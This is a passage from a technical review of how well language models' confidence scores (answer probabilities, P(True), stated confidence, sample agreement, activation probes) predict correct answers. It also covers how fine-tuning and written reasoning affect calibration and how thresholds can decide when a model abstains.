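| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC-Challenge | 55.5 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 59.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, TruthfulQA | 61.1 | 54.8 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B, TruthfulQA | 56.2 | 36.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, TruthfulQA | 61.4 | 49.4 |

The gain of 33 points on ARC-Challenge is striking, and it means that information about those mistakes was available in the model. But the first-pass score is a weak opponent. Dividing by length shrinks the gaps between options. If one of four ten-token options leads the others by 5 in total log-probability, it should get a probability of 0.98, but after the division it leads by only 0.5 and gets 0.35. Phalod also tested the version without the division, and it often did better than P(True) on TruthfulQA. (It may choose different answers, so the AUROCs aren't strictly comparable.)

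Letter probabilities have done much better than 55.5% in other studies. Plaut and colleagues measured an AUROC of 82.2% for the MSP of Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge, and the letter probability of Qwen2.5 7B reached 85.6% on the 100 questions about medical imaging. Neither result is directly comparable with Phalod's, but P(True) may have little advantage over the MSP of a letter on questions like these.

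P(True) helped Qwen2.5 7B much less on TruthfulQA than on ARC-Challenge, and it made results worse for three other models. This would be expected if some of the mistakes are misconceptions, because a model that gives a myth a high probability as an answer will probably also give "True" a high probability when asked about it. A second pass can catch slips, but it relies on the same training that produced the misconceptions. Phalod warns that the contrast between the datasets is not a clean test of this idea. The wording of the question also affects the results, as rephrasing it as an audit raised Qwen2.5 1.5B from 54.8% to 62.0%.

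An even simpler method is to have the model write down a confidence from 0 to 100. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, compared this stated confidence with three other scores on Llama 3.2 3B. They abbreviate one of them as "MSP", but it is the maximum sequence probability, meaning the probability of the whole reply. The AUROCs, in percent:

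| Questions | Stated confidence | Agreement between samples | Probability of the reply | Probability and agreement combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 64.6 | not reported | 67.3 | 68.7 |
| SQuAD (find the answer in a passage) | 57.3 | 75.8 | 83.6 | 84.4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 70.0 | 79.3 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54.8 | not reported | 83.8 | 78.6 |

Stated confidence came last on all four datasets. On GSM8K, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, though only 65.1% of its answers were right, which left little room to rank answers by confidence. BoolQ is the closest of the four to multiple choice, but the differences there are too small to trust because, with about 500 questions, the reply probability's AUROC has a margin of roughly ±5 points. The methods also didn't all score the same set of answers, and accuracy on TriviaQA ranged from about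 50% to 61% across methods.

### Agreement between samples

A model is probably more certain when it gives the same answer every time, but if the reply is a single letter, this agreement adds no information beyond the letter's probability. At a temperature of 1, a letter with a probability of 0.80 turns up in about 80% of many samples. Ten samples would estimate that probability with a standard error of 0.13, although the model has already computed it exactly. Agreement can add information only if something varies before the letter, such as the order of the options, the wording of the question or a written explanation.

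For longer answers, studies differ on whether the reply's probability or agreement between repeated replies better predicts correctness. Hobelsberger and colleagues report both measures on two datasets, and the reply's probability did better on each. But *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) found that agreement did better than stated confidence and perplexity (a length-adjusted version of the reply's probability) on every dataset and for both models it tested. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming, and the two best overall measure agreement. They also found that the results depend on the task and on how the model generates its answer.

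Part of the conflict may come from how researchers measure agreement. Hobelsberger and colleagues averaged the similarity between all pairs of five replies. That average measures how much the replies differ from one another, but not whether the others agree with the one being graded.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 hard multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). With 50 questions, a correlation of 0.31 has a 95% interval from about 0.03 to 0.54, so these results don't establish a ranking of the three signals. Stated confidence did best when measured by the area under the risk-coverage curve.

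Like the MSP, agreement among sampled answers can be high when the model favors a wrong answer. If a model gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 30% of the time, taking more samples makes a wrong majority more likely. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* reports that majority voting hurts small models on most hard science problems.

### Probes on the model's activations

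The signals so far all come from the model's output. A linear probe instead uses the hidden state, the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer inside the network. The probe is a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of those numbers, $w \cdot h + b$, and converts it to a probability that the answer is correct. Training the weights requires labelled examples, and running the probe requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have.

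A probe could plausibly detect mistakes that the MSP misses. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose, on benchmarks that included MMLU, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. Both probes could predict their targets from the hidden states, and the targets differed on some questions. The probe for the model's choice was often more than 90% accurate, and the probe for the correct option was less accurate. So the hidden state may sometimes point to the correct option even though the model chooses another.

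High accuracy on ready-made statements is limited evidence that a probe can predict a model's own mistakes, because recognising a false statement that someone else wrote is closer to fact-checking. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that probes were at least 80% accurate on TruthfulQA, HaluEval-QA and FEVER, while sampling-based methods mostly stayed near chance. But FEVER is a collection of claims to verify, and HaluEval-QA supplies false answers along with true ones. The reported accuracies are also those of the best layer for each model and dataset.

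Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, separated detecting an error from predicting failure. They built arithmetic problems with two to four steps and planted a wrong result in an earlier step, for example by adding 1 to it or multiplying it by 10. The model then had to continue from there. They trained a probe to tell these conversations from clean ones, and compared it with six signals from the output, including the lowest top-token probability in the reply. The AUROCs, in percent:

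| Model | Probe, planted error | Best output signal, planted error | Probe, wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98.5 | 57.4 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.7 | 62.2 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 99.4 | 58.7 | 51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 99.3 | 63.7 | 47 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning mode | 98.9 | 69.4 | 50 |

The probe detected almost every planted error, and the output signals missed most of them. It still reached at least 91% on a kind of error that Goel and colleagues had left out of its training, so it wasn't merely recognising particular kinds. But the last column is the one that matters for predicting correctness. Among conversations with a planted error, the probe couldn't tell whether the error spoiled the final answer or the model recovered.

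The hidden states may still contain information about failure, because Goel and colleagues trained the probe on a different question, whether the context contains an error, and in this comparison the answer was always yes. A probe trained directly on wrong final answers might do better. The test also had few useful cases, since the models solved only 23 to 31% of the problems in standard mode even without a planted error. The output signals weren't consistently better. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap between the top two tokens had an AUROC of 62.1% for predicting failure, but the average log-probability had 41.1%.

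Another objection to probes trained to predict correctness is that they may mostly measure how hard the question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this on models that pass their hidden state through the same layers repeatedly. Adding the hidden states to the output's log-probabilities raised the AUROC by 15.3 points. When the baseline also included simple features of the question, such as its length, the gain shrank to about 5 points. The log-probabilities and question features together reached 68.1%, and the hidden states alone 68.3%.

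So a fair test of a probe has to give its rival the same advantages. The MSP uses no labels, whereas a probe learns from a labelled set, and some of its lead may disappear once a classifier can learn from the MSP and the question's features too. Even very simple rules can be hard to beat. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), two probes tried to find where a chain of reasoning goes wrong, and in one pooled evaluation both did worse than a rule based on length in all 20 runs. (That comparison has its own flaws, because the stored labels marked some correct answers as wrong and the probes learned from those labels.)

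## What do chat fine-tuning and written reasoning do to the scores?

Chat fine-tuning tends to push a model's answer probabilities towards 1, and writing out reasoning before the answer pushes them further. This harms calibration, but it harms the ranking of answers only if wrong answers come to score higher than right ones, or if so many scores get so close to 1 that they hardly differ.

### Calibration of base and chat models

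*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that base models, which are trained only to predict text, were well calibrated on suitably formatted multiple-choice questions. Plaut and colleagues point out that this result covers a single series of models, and that the one fine-tuned model in the study was badly calibrated. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that calibration was worse after fine-tuning than before.

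To see whether this was typical of chat models, Plaut and colleagues sorted answers by MSP, split them into ten equal-sized groups, and measured calibration error across the groups. Most models had groups with an average MSP above 0.95 in which only about 60% of the answers were right. Calibration errors in the table are in percentage points.

| Model | Calibration error | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
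| Falcon 7B | 7.8 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.2 | 80.8 |
| Yi 34B | 11.5 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.5 | 62.8 |
| Falcon 40B | 15.1 | 43.8 |
| GPT-4o | 16.7 | 86.6 |
| Yi 6B | 19.5 | 53.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.1 | 67.5 |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 22.4 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.0 8B | 22.5 | 58.5 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 25.5 | 67.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 29.8 | 69.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32.2 | 40.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 32.2 | 58.1 |
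| Mistral 7B | 38.4 | 56.3 |

Falcon 7B has the lowest calibration error and the lowest accuracy. Its average MSP was at most 7.8 points above its accuracy, which puts it at about 37% or lower. The model gave low probabilities to nearly all of its answers and got most of them wrong, so it was well calibrated, but its AUROC was barely above chance.

Across the 15 models, the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.07 (p = 0.81). Plaut and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect chat models to become better calibrated as they become more capable. That is too strong for 15 data points, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.46. The result also depends heavily on the two Falcon models, without which the correlation is −0.56. (Dropping models after seeing the result can't establish a trend, but it does show how fragile the absence of one is.)

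Overconfidence can't explain all of GPT-4o's reported calibration error of 16.7 points. An MSP can't exceed 1, so if every group were overconfident, the average gap between MSP and accuracy could be no larger than the share of wrong answers, which is 13.4%. Either the MSP was too low in some groups, or tied scores made the groups unequal in size.

### Does fine-tuning erase the ranking?

Plaut and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning distorts a model's uncertainty information without erasing it. They acknowledge that their experiments don't measure the effect of fine-tuning, which they couldn't test directly because many base models didn't answer in the required format. The AUROCs of the better chat models show that a lot of information remains, but not how much there was before fine-tuning.

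In theory, reinforcement learning, which developers often use in later training, should distort the model's probabilities. Suppose that on a certain kind of question with two options, A is right 60% of the time. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.60. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the model to increase its reward. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is highest when the model always chooses A, which means giving it a probability of 1.

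Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original probabilities. With a standard form of this penalty, of strength $\beta$, the best new probabilities are

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y) \cdot \exp(r(y)/\beta)$$

where $r(y)$ is the average reward for answer $y$. For a model that starts out perfectly calibrated, $r(y)$ equals $p_{\text{old}}(y)$. With two options and $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of the top answer changes as follows:

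| Before | After |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.917 |
| 0.70 | 0.992 |
| 0.80 | 0.9994 |
| 0.90 | 0.99996 |

The scores are no longer calibrated, but their order is the same, so the AUROC hasn't changed. However, rounding to bfloat16 would make the last two values equal. Real training is also more complicated, because rewards may reflect things other than correctness, and each weight update affects many questions at once.

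*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compares base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models on four multiple-choice datasets, using normalised letter probabilities. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter, which Müller and colleagues call polarisation. Mistral's models were an exception, although the older Mistral 7B has the largest calibration error in the table above.

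They also claim that a polarised model has lost any ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. That doesn't follow from their calibration plots, which would put probabilities of 0.9994 and 0.99996 in the same bin, and they chose not to evaluate AUROC. Poor calibration does not always come with poor ranking. Llama 3.0 70B had a calibration error of 22.4 points but an AUROC of 81.7%. In Llama 3.1 70B, the error fell to 9.2 points, but the AUROC rose by only 1.6 points.

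The best test would be to measure the AUROC of the answer letter's score on the same questions before and after fine-tuning one model. The closest evidence comes from a different task, answering questions by extracting text from passages. *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026) used the probability of the whole answer as the score. A LLaMA model's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.2% after adaptation to a particular corpus. Recomputing the adapted model's score at temperatures from 0.5 to 5 didn't undo the loss, giving AUROCs between 58.9% and 60.2%.

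This result suggests that fine-tuning can damage the ranking too. But it comes from only one model, and the training adapted that model to a corpus instead of turning it into a chat model. The estimates are also imprecise. Another AUROC in the study, 72.6%, has a 95% interval from 59.2% to 84.4%.

Fine-tuning doesn't always harm calibration. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict users' likes in a Luxembourgish dataset. The model's calibration error fell to 0.6 points, and its average confidence was 78.3% when it was right and 66.2% when it was wrong. This result fits the argument above, because training on labelled outcomes normally uses cross-entropy.

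*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) likewise found that good calibration emerges from ordinary pretraining, even in models with a billion parameters or fewer, and that later training can break it. The paper compared a pretrained Mistral 7B with versions trained on instructions and on human preferences. But it measured the calibration of sampled answers grouped by meaning, not of the MSP.

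Reinforcement learning can also improve a confidence score if the reward depends on that score. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to state how likely its answer was to be wrong. They rewarded it for matching an estimate based on how much its sampled answers varied. On trivia and search questions, the AUROC of the stated uncertainty rose from 51.9% to 81.5%, and the calibration error fell from 42.0 to 7.2 points. On school mathematics, which wasn't part of the training, the AUROC rose from 53.8% to 66.7%. The answers came from the original model, so the training improved a separate report of uncertainty and did not change the MSP.

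### The final letter after written reasoning

A letter's MSP depends on the text before it, which now includes the reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer must be B", then "B" is by far the most likely next letter, whether or not the reasoning is sound. So the MSP mostly measures how well the letter agrees with the text before it.

The model's uncertainty about the question may instead lie in which reasoning it happens to write. Let $x$ be the question and $r$ a possible piece of reasoning. The overall probability of ending up with B is

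$$P(\text{B} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x) \cdot P(\text{B} \mid x, r)$$

Suppose that a model's reasoning leads to B 60% of the time and to C 40% of the time, and that the model then gives the matching letter a probability of 0.99. The MSP is 0.99 in every reply, even though the model chooses B only about 60% of the time. Sampling several replies reveals this uncertainty, which can't be seen from the MSP of a single reply.

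Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, asked seven models to answer MMLU questions both directly and after at least three steps of reasoning, and recorded the probability of the chosen letter. This probability was higher after reasoning in all seven models, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. The table gives the calibration errors in percentage points. The last two columns cover only questions on which a model chose the same option with and without reasoning.

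| Model | Direct | With reasoning | Direct, same answer | With reasoning, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 28 | 6 | 21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 11 | 29 | 6 | 21 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 38 | 22 | 29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23 | 24 | 17 | 19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 22 | 30 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 21 | 18 | 12 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 11 | 7 | 9 |

On questions where a model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, calibration error rose with reasoning for every model. Accuracy on these questions is identical in both conditions, so the increase must come from the change in probabilities. Over all questions, the two GPT models became better calibrated, probably because reasoning corrected enough of their answers to offset the added confidence.

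Reasoning also made the models considerably more confident in their wrong answers in subjects such as history and moral disputes, where accuracy hardly changed or even fell.

The probability of the final letter can still contain some information about whether the answer is correct. In one example from Fu and colleagues, a model followed a coherent but mistaken argument to option C and gave it a probability of 94%, compared with over 99% after correct reasoning. In another, a model had to pick the condition that is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Its reasoning described all four options as symptoms, but it then correctly chose bradycardia (a slow heartbeat). The probability of that answer was about 10 points higher than when the model answered directly, even though the reasoning gave no support for the choice, so agreement with the preceding text does not fully explain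 the increase.

Models trained to reason differ in how close the probability of their chosen letter gets to 1. Müller and colleagues found that the final letter was almost always near certain in OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral, which tended to settle on an option early in their reasoning. Qwen3 and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 compared several options in their reasoning, and their final probabilities stayed more spread out. These models were calibrated about as well as the base models, or better. The difference follows the developer more closely than the model's size, which suggests that training methods matter, but Müller and colleagues couldn't test this because they had no access to the training details.

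### Several answers to one question

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* reports that token certainty averaged over a reply ranked questions better than it ranked replies to the same question. The researchers sampled 512 replies to each question from five models: Qwen3 8B and 32B, GPT-OSS 20B, and two Gemma 4 models. The questions were 60 competition mathematics problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, which have numerical answers, and 198 multiple-choice questions from GPQA-Diamond.

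They computed four scores at every token and averaged each score over the reply:

- The top log-probability is the logarithm of the MSP.
- Negative entropy is minus the entropy, summed over the 20 most likely tokens.
- Self-certainty is minus the average log-probability of those 20 tokens, so it is high when the alternatives are very unlikely.
- The logit gap is the top token's logit minus that of the 20th token.

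The within-question AUROC is the chance that a correct reply scores higher than a wrong reply to the same question. The cross-question measure, called the C-index, takes two questions that the model answers correctly at different rates. It is the chance that the question with the higher success rate also has the higher average score. Both are 50% for a useless score. The results below, in percent, are averages over the five models and three benchmarks:

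| Score | Within question | Across questions | Across questions with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 61.5 | 74.0 | 66.6 |
| Self-certainty | 61.5 | 73.3 | 66.1 |
| Negative entropy | 53.2 | 66.4 | 60.8 |
| Top log-probability | 52.8 | 65.9 | 60.6 |

The last column leaves out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, because the within-question measure is undefined for them. This makes the comparison fairer, and the advantage across questions shrinks. The remaining advantage could be due to chance for the logit gap and self-certainty, but it is still statistically clear for the other two scores.

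The top log-probability, the score most closely related to the MSP, was therefore almost useless for choosing among replies to the same question. Only Gemma 4 E4B did much better than chance, at 66.7%. The other four models ranged from 47.1% to 50.8%. On GPQA-Diamond, the one multiple-choice benchmark, the average was 54.6% within questions and 63.9% across them.

This doesn't contradict the higher AUROCs for letters chosen without reasoning. In an ordinary benchmark run, the model answers each question once, so the AUROC compares right answers with wrong answers to other questions. Even in this study, about 99% of the pairs of right and wrong replies came from different questions. Pooling all the replies gave the top log-probability an AUROC of 69.7%, but among pairs from the same question, the right reply scored higher only 50.7% of the time.

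### Where in the reply to read the score

A score computed before the model starts reasoning is the same for every reply to a question. It can indicate that the question is hard, but its within-question AUROC is exactly 50%, because every pair of replies is tied. The letter probability from a direct answer is one such score, and it applies to the direct answer, which may differ from the one the model reaches after reasoning.

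Early parts of the reasoning behave almost the same way. Here are the logit-gap results from *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* for different parts of the reply, in percent:

| Tokens averaged | Within question | Across questions |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 50.0 | 72.3 |
| Whole reply | 61.5 | 74.0 |
| Last 1,000 | 62.6 | 73.1 |

The first 1,000 tokens identify hard questions nearly as well as the whole reply, but they can't separate right replies from wrong ones. Which part of the reply is used matters more for the top log-probability. Using only the first 1,000 tokens raised its C-index from 65.9% to 70.9%, and using only the last 1,000 raised its within-question AUROC from 52.8% to 58.5%.

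The logit gap on the final answer's tokens alone was a weak predictor of correctness, with a within-question AUROC of 63.3%. This was higher on average than the AUROC for the reasoning or the closing summary. Removing the answer from the last 1,000 tokens left the AUROC almost unchanged, at 62.8%, so the surrounding text contains much the same information.

Averaging over the whole reply can give higher scores to replies that contain more numbers, because digits are easier to predict than words. The geometric mean of the top probability was about 0.77 for tokens with ordinary words and 0.98 for tokens with digits. But this isn't the main reason the top log-probability did poorly, since leaving out digits and a small group of unclassified tokens raised its within-question AUROC by less than a point.

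The researchers used the difference between early and late tokens to save computation. Their method saves tokens by taking fewer samples when the early tokens indicate an easy question, and it gives more weight to replies with high certainty in their last 500 tokens. It reached 79.5% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for a majority vote over 256 replies, and used only 17.6% as many tokens. The weighted vote added 1.1 points over a plain majority vote on the same replies, but it didn't help every model.

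*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) compares scores with and without reasoning. For Llama 3.1 70B on one task, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 66.5% to 65.5% when the prompt asked for reasoning, while the AUROC of a score based on the model's attention weights fell from 72.8% to 50.6%.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found a much larger loss for token-based scores in models that answer questions about images. It measured how well each score ranked answers, with 0 being random and 1 perfect. On photographs of pets, average token entropy scored 0.735 for the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL 8B and 0.086 for the reasoning version. The two versions were trained differently, so written reasoning may not explain the whole drop. Scores based on agreement between sampled answers improved with reasoning.

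That improvement may not be general. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that agreement predicted correctness better without reasoning than with it on three of five datasets, but none of the differences was statistically clear.

*When Thinking Hurts* (2026), which also tested a model on images, directly compared the entropy of the answer with the entropy over the reasoning. Among replies where the model answered "yes", the answer's entropy had an AUROC of 43.2% for detecting mistakes, which is worse than chance, while the entropy over the reasoning reached 78.6%. But the 43.2% figure pools two benchmarks, on which the answer's entropy scored 49.2% and 66.2% separately. Both are higher than the pooled figure, so the below-chance result comes from differences between the benchmarks.

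The length of the reasoning alone had an AUROC of 77.6% in that study, almost as high as the AUROC of its entropy. Models tend to write more when a problem is hard, so a score averaged over the reasoning may add little to a count of its tokens. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) describes a way to check this, which is to compare only replies to the same problem, leave out those that were cut off before giving an answer, and recompute the AUROC after removing the effect of length.

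## Can the scores tell a model when to abstain?

To turn a ranking into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, and the best choice depends on how costly a wrong answer is. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and $-c$ for a wrong answer. If an answer is right with probability $p$, answering earns on average

$$p - c(1-p) = (1+c)p - c$$

This is positive when $p$ exceeds $c/(1+c)$. The break-even probability is therefore 1/2 for $c = 1$, 2/3 for $c = 2$ and 4/5 for $c = 4$. (This is Chow's rule in exam points.)

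*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes using the rule in reverse. Exam instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and each mistake would lose $t/(1-t)$ points. A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3 points. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule and stresses that $p$ must be the true probability of being right.

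A chat model's MSP usually isn't the true probability that its answer is correct. In most of the models that Plaut and colleagues tested, answers with an MSP above 0.95 could be correct only about 60% of the time. At $c = 2$, a model following the 2/3 rule would give those answers and lose an average of 0.2 points on each.

### Choosing the threshold

The usual remedy is to grade some answers and pick the threshold that would have earned the most points on them. Here are the eight answers from the AUROC example again, with the total score for each possible threshold:

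| Threshold | Answer at this score | Total at $c = 1$ | Total at $c = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | right | 2 | 2 |
| 0.93 | wrong | 1 | 0 |
| 0.90 | right | 2 | 1 |
| 0.80 | right | 3 | 2 |
| 0.70 | wrong | 2 | 0 |
| 0.60 | right | 3 | 1 |
| 0.55 | wrong | 2 | −1 |

At $c = 1$, thresholds of 0.80 and 0.60 tie for best, and at $c = 2$, 0.95 and 0.80 do. Eight answers are too few to choose between the tied thresholds. Choosing a threshold this way doesn't require calibrated scores, so it works for the Max Logit too.

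Another option is to recalibrate the probabilities using the graded answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, did this for GPT-4o with 1,000 graded questions. The best temperature was 4.1, which shrinks the gaps between logits to about a quarter. If only two options are plausible, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.75. Once the probabilities are accurate, the $c/(1+c)$ rule gives the threshold for any penalty.

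### Results for 15 models

Plaut and colleagues chose each model's threshold on 20 random questions and tested it on the rest. The table gives some of their results for the MSP, in points per 100 questions:

| Model | Penalty | Always answering | With the threshold | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 1 | −41.2 | −0.5 | 89.9% |
| Falcon 7B | 2 | −111.8 | −5.7 | 89.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 35.0 | 38.0 | 15.3% |
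| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2 | 2.5 | 27.9 | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 1 | 56.8 | 56.8 | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 2 | 35.2 | 46.5 | 42.4% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 73.2 | 73.5 | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 59.9 | 61.4 | 2.2% |

Falcon 7B has the largest gains, although its confidence score is nearly the least useful, with an AUROC of 52.5%. At $c = 1$, declining 89.9% of the questions at random would have raised its result from −41.2 to about −4.2, so most of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. Declining every question would have been better still, with a result of 0.

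GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain at $c = 2$ came partly from abstaining more often on questions it would have got wrong. Its score and abstention rate imply that, per 100 questions, it declined about 24 that it would have got wrong and 22 that it would have got right. This raised its accuracy from 67.5% on all questions to about 84% on those it answered.

Llama 3.0 70B has a higher AUROC than GPT-3.5 Turbo (81.7% against 75.6%) but gained less than half as much at $c = 2$, and nothing at $c = 1$. At $c = 2$, it declined about 18 wrong answers and 24 right ones, so 58% of the declined answers were right. Declining them gained points because 58% is below the break-even point of 2/3. At $c = 1$, the break-even point is 1/2, so the same threshold would have lost 6.6 points. A confidence score can rank answers well and still be of no use at a low penalty if even the answers it ranks lowest are more likely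 right than wrong.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a large gain from abstaining, because the gain also depends on how many mistakes the model makes, how heavily each one is penalized and how well the threshold is chosen.

WinoGrande is an extreme case because it has only two options. A blind guess scores zero on average at $c = 1$, so abstaining can help only on questions where the model does worse than guessing. At $c = 1$, 7 of the 15 models scored lower on WinoGrande than if they had always answered, even with thresholds chosen separately for each dataset. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 21.6 to 16.9 when it declined 61.1% of the questions. At $c = 2$ it declined the same share and rose from −17.7 to 5.9.

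Plaut and colleagues report that their method did at least as well as always answering, except for a drop of 0.3 points with Llama 3.1 8B's Max Logit at $c = 1$. Their table has two more exceptions, both with the Max Logit. Mixtral fell from 38.1 to 34.2 at $c = 1$, and Llama 3.1 70B fell from 42.5 to 41.1 at $c = 2$.

Always answering is also an easy opponent when it scores below zero. A harder one is to answer everything if that scores above zero and nothing otherwise, which requires no confidence score at all. Averaging the MSP results over all 15 models gives:

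| Policy | $c = 1$ | $c = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 22.9 | −15.6 |
| Answer everything or nothing, whichever is better | 27.8 | 10.6 |
| Threshold chosen on 10 questions | 28.5 | 14.5 |
| Threshold chosen on 20 questions | 29.4 | 16.2 |
| Threshold chosen on half of all questions | 30.6 | 18.7 |

Most of the average improvement comes from silencing models that shouldn't be answering at all. The MSP adds 1.6 points to that at $c = 1$ and 5.6 at $c = 2$ with 20 graded questions. (The all-or-nothing policy has a small unfair advantage, since it uses each model's overall score to decide.)

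Plaut and colleagues report that 20 questions worked almost as well as half the data, and that 10 worked much worse. This fits the Max Logit well, which averaged 6.6 with 10 questions, 11.6 with 20 and 12.7 with half the data over the 13 open models at $c = 2$. But the MSP improved at least as much from 20 questions to half the data as it did from 10 to 20.

With so few questions, luck matters a lot, especially for accurate models. GPT-4o scored 65.8 at $c = 2$ with a threshold chosen on 10 questions, 61.4 with one chosen on 20, and 66.1 with one chosen on half the data. On ARC-Challenge, where it is right 96.3% of the time, a sample of 20 questions has a 47% chance of containing no mistakes. There is then no reason to set a threshold that declines any questions, and GPT-4o declined none on ARC-Challenge. A sample for choosing a threshold should be large enough to include a fair number of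 errors.

### Letting the model decide

A simpler method is to offer the model an option to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o on 1,000 four-option questions adapted from a short factual question set. The model got 63.7% right without the option. With it, the model abstained on 56.6% of the questions, got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong.

GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1%, a small improvement given that it abstained on more than half the questions. Its exam score fell from 27.4 to 16.6 points at $c = 1$ and rose from −8.9 to 3.2 at $c = 2$.

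A threshold on the answer probabilities should do much better, because their AUROC was 90%. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, the 43.4% of answers with the highest scores would be about 94% right. The model tended to abstain when its recalibrated probability was low, and was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77%. But the transition was gradual, so it often answered below that point and abstained above it. The prompt may also have encouraged unnecessary abstentions, since it included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option.

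He and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow an accuracy target stated in the prompt. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, which was still about 9 points below the 90% target.

### Keeping more than one option

A system that is unsure between two options doesn't have to choose one or decline. Conformal prediction returns a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues (2025), in *Monty Hall and Optimized Conformal Prediction to Improve Decision-Making with LLMs*, apply it to multiple choice as follows:

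1. Run the model on a set of graded questions and record the normalised probability of the correct option for each, whether or not the model chose it.
2. Set the threshold so that about 95% of these probabilities are at or above it. With 1,000 questions, this is the 50th lowest.
3. On a new question, keep every option whose probability reaches the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.10 and the four letters have probabilities of 0.83, 0.04, 0.12 and 0.01, the set contains A and C. If the probabilities are 0.47, 0.29, 0.17 and 0.06, it contains A, B and C.

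The 95% guarantee holds however badly calibrated the probabilities are, as long as the graded and new questions come from the same distribution, but poor scores make the sets larger. With four options per question, Llama 3 8B needed to keep an average of 2.56 on MMLU and 3.34 on TruthfulQA, which rules out very little on TruthfulQA. On ToolAlpaca, where the model picks the right software tool for a task, 1.17 options were enough.

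A model can also use the size of the set to decide when to abstain. Vishwakarma and colleagues let the model answer only if its set was small enough and passed the other questions to a human. Stricter limits raised accuracy but left more questions for the human. The 95% is an average over all questions, so the rate can be lower for the ones the model answers. Suppose half the sets contain one option, which is right 90% of the time, and the other half contain all four. The sets then contain the right option 95% of the time, but a model that answers only from the single-option sets gets 10% of its answers wrong.

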